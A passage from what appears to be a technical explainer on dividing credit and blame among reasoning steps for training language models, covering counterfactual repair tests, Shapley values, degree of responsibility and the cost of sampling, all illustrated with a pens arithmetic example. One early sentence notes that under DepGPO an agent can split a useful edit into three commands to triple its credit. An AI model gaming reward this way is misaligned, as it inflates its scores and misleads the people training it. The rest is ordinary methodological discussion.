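| Weigh a mistake by what rests on it | No | Yes | By how much the answer uses it | By how much the answer uses it |

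The entries for splitting differ because RECAP gives each word the weight of its step, while DepGPO adds up the credits of all the commands in a step. Splitting a step therefore changes little in RECAP, but in DepGPO, an agent that splits one useful edit into three commands triples the step's credit.

RECAP and DepGPO can reward an added mistake because the final answer sets the sign of every advantage. If the model follows the slip in S1 with 86 − 20 = 76, it reaches the correct answer of 137 dollars, and the solution's advantage changes from negative to positive. Seven of the eight solutions in the group would then be right, each with an advantage of +0.38. Nonnegative weights cannot penalize either slip, although a weight of zero would stop training from reinforcing them. DARS also keeps an advantage based on the whole attempt alongside its step rewards, so the final answer still influences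 how training treats S4 with either method of adding credit.

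## Dividing blame among several mistakes

A dependency graph shows which steps depend on the mistake in S1, but not how to divide the penalty when a solution contains two native mistakes. In one approach, a grader corrects a native mistake, recomputes the steps that depend on it, and assigns blame according to whether the answer becomes right.

Correcting S1 to 96 changes the next two results to 76 and 152. S4 stays at 15 and the answer becomes 137, so S1 gets all the blame. If the grader corrected S1 but left "86 − 20 = 66" in place, the answer would still be 117 and the error in S1 would appear to have no effect.

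*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to failed attempts by agents. A language model proposes three corrections for each step, and the method works out the later steps again after each correction. A step scores 1 if any of its corrections leads to success and 0 otherwise. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failures on four benchmarks, including 173 of 330 on grade-school mathematics. In most of the repaired attempts, only one or two steps scored 1.

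### Where one repair at a time fails

Suppose the model also gets S4 wrong, writing 3 × 5 = 18, so that its answer is 132 − 18 = 114. Correcting only S1 gives 134, and correcting only S4 gives 117. The answer becomes right only if the grader corrects both, so the simple test gives each mistake zero blame.

The test can also assign too much blame. Suppose the question adds that the shop has savings of 90 and 50 dollars, and asks whether it can pay a 130-dollar bill from either the pen money alone or the savings alone. The model gets 117 for the pen money because of S1, miscalculates the total savings as 120, and answers no. Correcting either mistake changes the answer to yes, so the test gives each one full blame for the same wrong answer.

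*Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) compares ways of choosing a single repair for each of 329 failed solutions, 301 of which had errors in more than one place. Repairing the earliest error worked best, but it rescued only 18.6 percent of those 301. The next best policy rescued 15.3 percent, and the difference could be due to chance. An early repair also makes the model rewrite more of the solution, which may itself help.

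The same problem arises when a method assigns credit for good work by removing one contributor at a time. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) calls this "mutual masking". If several sampled answers use the same valid approach, removing any one of them changes little, so each gets little credit.

### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in a 1953 paper on dividing a team's earnings among its members. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes a player's value as the amount the player would add, on average, to the worth of a coalition formed at random.

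To apply this to reasoning, let the native mistakes be the players. Let v(S) be 1 if repairing exactly the mistakes in the set S gives the right answer, and 0 if it doesn't. The grader repairs the mistakes one at a time in a random order, and each mistake's blame is the average change in v when its turn comes. For n mistakes, the blame for mistake i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

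where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of mistakes in S. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, list the four axioms that only this formula satisfies:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the difference between repairing everything and repairing nothing.
- Symmetry: two players that always make the same difference get the same share.
- Nullity: a player that never makes a difference gets zero.
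- Linearity: if v is a weighted sum of two measures, the shares are the same weighted sum of the shares for each measure.

When S1 and S4 both contain slips, the second repair restores the correct answer, whichever slip it fixes. Each slip is repaired second in half the orders, so each gets half the blame. In the example with the bill, the first repair restores the correct answer, and each slip again gets half the blame.

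In *From Outcomes to Components*, Ye and Hu (2026) apply the two-player formula to real failures. They planted faults in a database and a traffic simulation and had language models propose repairs. Each repair has two parts, the records to change and the change to make. They ran each repair as proposed, with each part corrected alone, and with both corrected. In one case, the proposed repair removed 5.5 percent of the damage. It removed 5.1 percent with only the records corrected, −0.8 percent with only the change corrected, and 100 percent with both corrected. On the simple test, correcting the change looks slightly harmful, at −0.063, but its Shapley share is 0.443. The share for the records is 0.502.

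Some methods described as Shapley-based use a simpler calculation. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) credits each worker in a team of agents with the reward lost when that worker alone is removed. The paper presents this as an approximation of the Shapley value, but the calculation is the one-at-a-time test and has the same faults.

The Shapley value also hides whether the grader has to repair both of two slips or only one, because each slip gets one half in either case. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead lists every smallest set of repairs that restores success. The list has one entry for the slips in S1 and S4, containing both repairs, and two entries for the bill, each containing a single repair. On 90 constructed cases, the method found the complete list every time with an average of 25.3 reruns, compared with 56.3 for trying everything.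 It tries only single repairs and pairs, so it would miss a failure that needs three repairs.

### When two slips cancel

Suppose S1 gives 86, which is 10 too low, and S2 gives 86 − 20 = 76, which is 10 too high for its premise, so the final answer is 137. Assume that each slip stays the same size when the grader repairs the other. Repairing only S1 gives 96 − 20 = 86 pens and an answer of 157. Repairing only S2 gives 66 pens and an answer of 117. Repairing both gives 137 again.

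Repairing a slip therefore changes v by −1 if it is repaired first and by +1 if it is repaired second, which averages to zero. The axioms allow only this result, because the answer is right both before any repairs and after all of them, so the shares must add up to zero, and symmetry makes them equal.

The assumption about size affects how the blame is divided. If the model wrote 76 because it remembered the number, it would still write 76 after a correct S1, and no second slip would remain. Repairing S1 would leave the answer right, while repairing S2 alone would make it wrong. S1 would get a blame of one half and S2 a blame of minus one half, which amounts to credit for offsetting the mistake in S1.

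Zero blame is acceptable for explaining a wrong answer, since there isn't one here, but not for judging the reasoning, which contains two native mistakes. Errors that partly cancel also occur in practice. Ye and Hu found that in 6 of 114 traffic repairs, correcting either part alone made the result worse but correcting both improved it. In 17 of 108 database repairs, correcting the change but not the selection of rows did harm. One model had selected 85,988 rows when only 21,233 were faulty, and reduced their values by 7.7 percent instead of the 25.4 percent needed. Applying the correct reduction to all the selected rows would have done more damage to those that weren't faulty.

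The remedy is to redefine v as the share of sound steps. Assume that a conclusion needs all its premises and that valid steps stay valid when the grader recomputes them. Each unsound step then lowers v by 0.2, and the Shapley value divides that loss equally among the native mistakes the step depends on, including any of its own. In the solution with two cancelling slips, the slip in S1 gets all of the loss for S1 and half of the loss for S2, S3 and S5, for a total of 0.5. The slip in S2 gets the remaining 0.3. The calculation needs only validity labels and the dependency graph, with no reruns.

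Even with this measure, a second mistake can make the first look less serious. S1's blame would be 0.8 if it were the only mistake, but it is 0.5 when S2 is also wrong. If v measures the answer, S1's blame falls from 1 to 0.5 when the model also gets the unrelated delivery cost wrong. That violates the requirement that a mistake not change the scores of independent steps. The Shapley value is therefore better for explaining one failure than for setting penalties in training, where making a second mistake shouldn't reduce the penalty for the first.

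### Inherited mistakes and the order of repair

Suppose a grader treats all four false sentences in the original pens solution as players. Changing the result of S2 to 76, of S3 to 152, or of S5 to 137 would fix the answer, as would correcting S1. Each sentence then gets a quarter of the blame, so three valid steps bear most of the penalty for the slip in S1. Splitting S3 into two lines would reduce S1's share to a fifth.

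Inherited mistakes disappear once the grader repairs S1 and recomputes, so they shouldn't count as separate players. The test in *CausalFlow* doesn't exclude them: if a proposed correction changes S2's result to 76, S2 scores 1 even though its subtraction was right.

Restricting the order of repair gives the same result in this case. Faigle and Kern (1992), in *The Shapley value for cooperative games under precedence constraints*, average only over orders that respect a given ranking of the players. Frye and colleagues let the user give some orders more weight than others, which drops the symmetry axiom and keeps the other three. In their "distal" version, causes come before their effects. If S1 comes first, it gets all the blame, because repairing it leaves nothing else to fix. In their "proximate" version, effects come first, and S5 gets all the blame.

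Putting causes first works badly when both mistakes are native. Suppose S1 gives 86 and S2 gives 86 − 20 = 56, so both must be repaired to get the right answer. Repairing S1 first leaves the answer wrong, and repairing S2 then corrects it, so S2 gets all the blame. If the two mistakes cancel out, S1 gets −1 and S2 gets +1. Mistakes in S1 and S4 still get one half each, because no arrow connects them and both orders are allowed.

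*SPRM* (Bao, Ip and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the steps can come in only one order, a step's share is the change in the solution's value when the model adds that step. With the invented chances of reaching 137 used earlier, S2, S3 and S5 again lose credit, 0.1 each, for a mistake they inherited.

Bao and colleagues avoid using these differences because small errors in estimating the value can reverse a difference's sign. They train a small model to predict from all the steps together whether the answer is right. They then gradually change the steps' numerical representations from blank to their real values and add up each step's influence on the prediction as they change. They use these totals as training labels for a process reward model. In one of their checks, they also ignore negative interactions between steps to avoid penalizing later steps repeatedly for one earlier error.

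The resulting scorer reached 60.0 on ProcessBench without any step labels, compared with 55.0 for a larger scorer trained on the human labels in PRM800K. Bao and colleagues report 35.5 for labels based on differences and 50.2 for their basic method. But all three figures for the difference labels (accuracy on flawed solutions, accuracy on correct ones, and the combined score) match those of a baseline that gives every step the solution's final label. The comparison may therefore not have tested difference labels separately. ProcessBench also requires finding only the first mistake, so a good score is weak evidence that a method divides blame well among several.

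### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how close a cause came to making the difference by itself. If k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the cause, its degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1)

When a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree of responsibility for the win is 1/6. When the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters has a degree of responsibility of 1. These degrees needn't add up to 1.

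The next table compares the three measures for the same pairs of mistakes.

| Measure | Both repairs needed | Either repair enough | Slips that cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| One repair at a time | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | −1 and −1 |
| Shapley value | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ | 0 and 0 |
| Degree of responsibility | ½ and ½ | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

Unlike the Shapley value, responsibility distinguishes the first two cases. The zeros for cancelling slips have a different cause. Chockler and Halpern assign responsibility only for outcomes that happened, and the model didn't give a wrong answer. Each slip is fully responsible for the right answer, since repairing either one alone would make the answer wrong.

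With three mistakes, the Shapley value can be more informative than responsibility. Suppose correcting the answer requires repairing A and either B or C. All three have a responsibility of one half, because repairing any one of them corrects the answer only after one other repair. The Shapley value gives A two thirds and B and C one sixth each, because the answer can't be corrected without repairing A.

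The survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments on a group counting game in which Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility predicted how participants assigned responsibility more accurately than a simple counterfactual model did. That supports using it in explanations for people, but there is no need to imitate their judgments in training.

Chockler and Halpern use "blame" differently, to mean the degree of responsibility an agent could have expected before acting. In a firing squad of ten with one live bullet, only the marksman who fires it is responsible for the death. If none of the ten knows who has the bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

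### The cost of trying every combination

For n mistakes, the Shapley formula needs 2ⁿ runs, one for each combination of repairs. The original pens solution needs two runs if only native mistakes are players, and 32 if all five sentences are. Ten mistakes need 1,024 runs, and twenty need more than a million. *The Shapley value for cooperative games under precedence constraints* proves that every exact algorithm needs exponentially many operations in the general case.

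When there are many mistakes, sampling random orders takes fewer runs than trying every combination. If no repair ever makes the answer worse, Hoeffding's inequality (the bound used to set the number of runs in ARES) shows that 300 orders are enough for twenty mistakes. With 90 percent probability, every share is then within 0.1 of its true value, after about 5,700 runs. The same guarantee for ten mistakes needs about 2,400 runs, more than the 1,024 needed to try every combination.

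Whether the extra runs are worthwhile depends on how much the parts interact. *SkillShapley* (2026) calculates exact Shapley values for blocks of agents' written instructions. Deleting the blocks with the highest values reduced performance faster than deleting the blocks that had the largest effect when removed one at a time. *SalaMAnder* (2025) applies Shapley values to mathematical expressions in chains of reasoning, but acknowledges that dependence among the components causes problems.

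### Random continuations

After a repair, a language model usually has to rewrite the later steps, and it may reach the right answer by chance. Suppose a tester replaces S4 in the original pens solution, which is correct, with an identical sentence. In the invented figures, the model reaches 137 from there 10 percent of the time. If at least one success in three attempts is enough to give a step full blame, S4 gets it 27 percent of the time, although it contains no mistake.

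*EDIT* (2026) tested such repairs in models that grade students' answers. It rewrote the step considered responsible for a wrong mark and sampled four continuations. At least one reached the right mark in 33.5 percent of cases on biology answers and 22.0 percent on history answers. A control that rewrote a random step at a similar position succeeded in 30.0 and 16.6 percent. Most of the apparent repairs therefore didn't depend on finding the right step. A fair test has to subtract the control's success rate, and it should average over continuations instead of keeping the best one.

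Another way to reduce chance effects is to change as little as possible between runs. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, do this for agents in small simulated environments. They keep each recorded event whose inputs are unchanged and resample the rest. For a chain of reasoning, the dependency graph could identify each sentence's inputs. After repairing S1, the tester would keep S4 word for word and recompute S2, S3 and S5.

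Their method also shows that credit depends on what replaces an action. In a game where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, nearly all 13 steps got similar credit when the replacements were random moves, but the steps after the door got almost none when the replacements came from a program that could already navigate. In the pens example, S1 gets full blame if it is replaced with the right product, but would get only half if it were replaced with whatever the model usually writes and the model gets 12 × 8 wrong half the time. The method's estimates became less reliable for longer chains, because random replacements rarely left a successful sequence intact.

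Repairing mistakes in sequence avoids the combinations. In *Learning from Repaired Reasoning* (2026), a model replaces the faulty part of a solution, discards everything after it and continues. If the answer is still wrong, the search for the next mistake covers only the new text. This can fix a solution that needs several repairs, but it doesn't measure blame for the original mistakes. If S1 and S4 both contain slips, repairing S1 discards S4. If the model then gets the delivery cost right, the original mistake in S4 is never found.

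Some failures have no clear mistake to repair. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) studied a model that solved only 27.8 percent of its problems, and found a locatable false equation in 32.9 percent of its failures. In about half of those, the false equation was the first step, so at most 16 percent of the failures had a correct beginning that a repair could keep. Retrying with a diagnosis fixed 18.5 percent of the failures, and retrying without one fixed 15.1 percent. A dependency graph could save part of a solution even when the first step is wrong, as it saves S4 in the pens solution. But if a model misunderstands the whole problem, correcting its sentences one by one amounts to writing a new solution, and the blame can't be divided among the original sentences.
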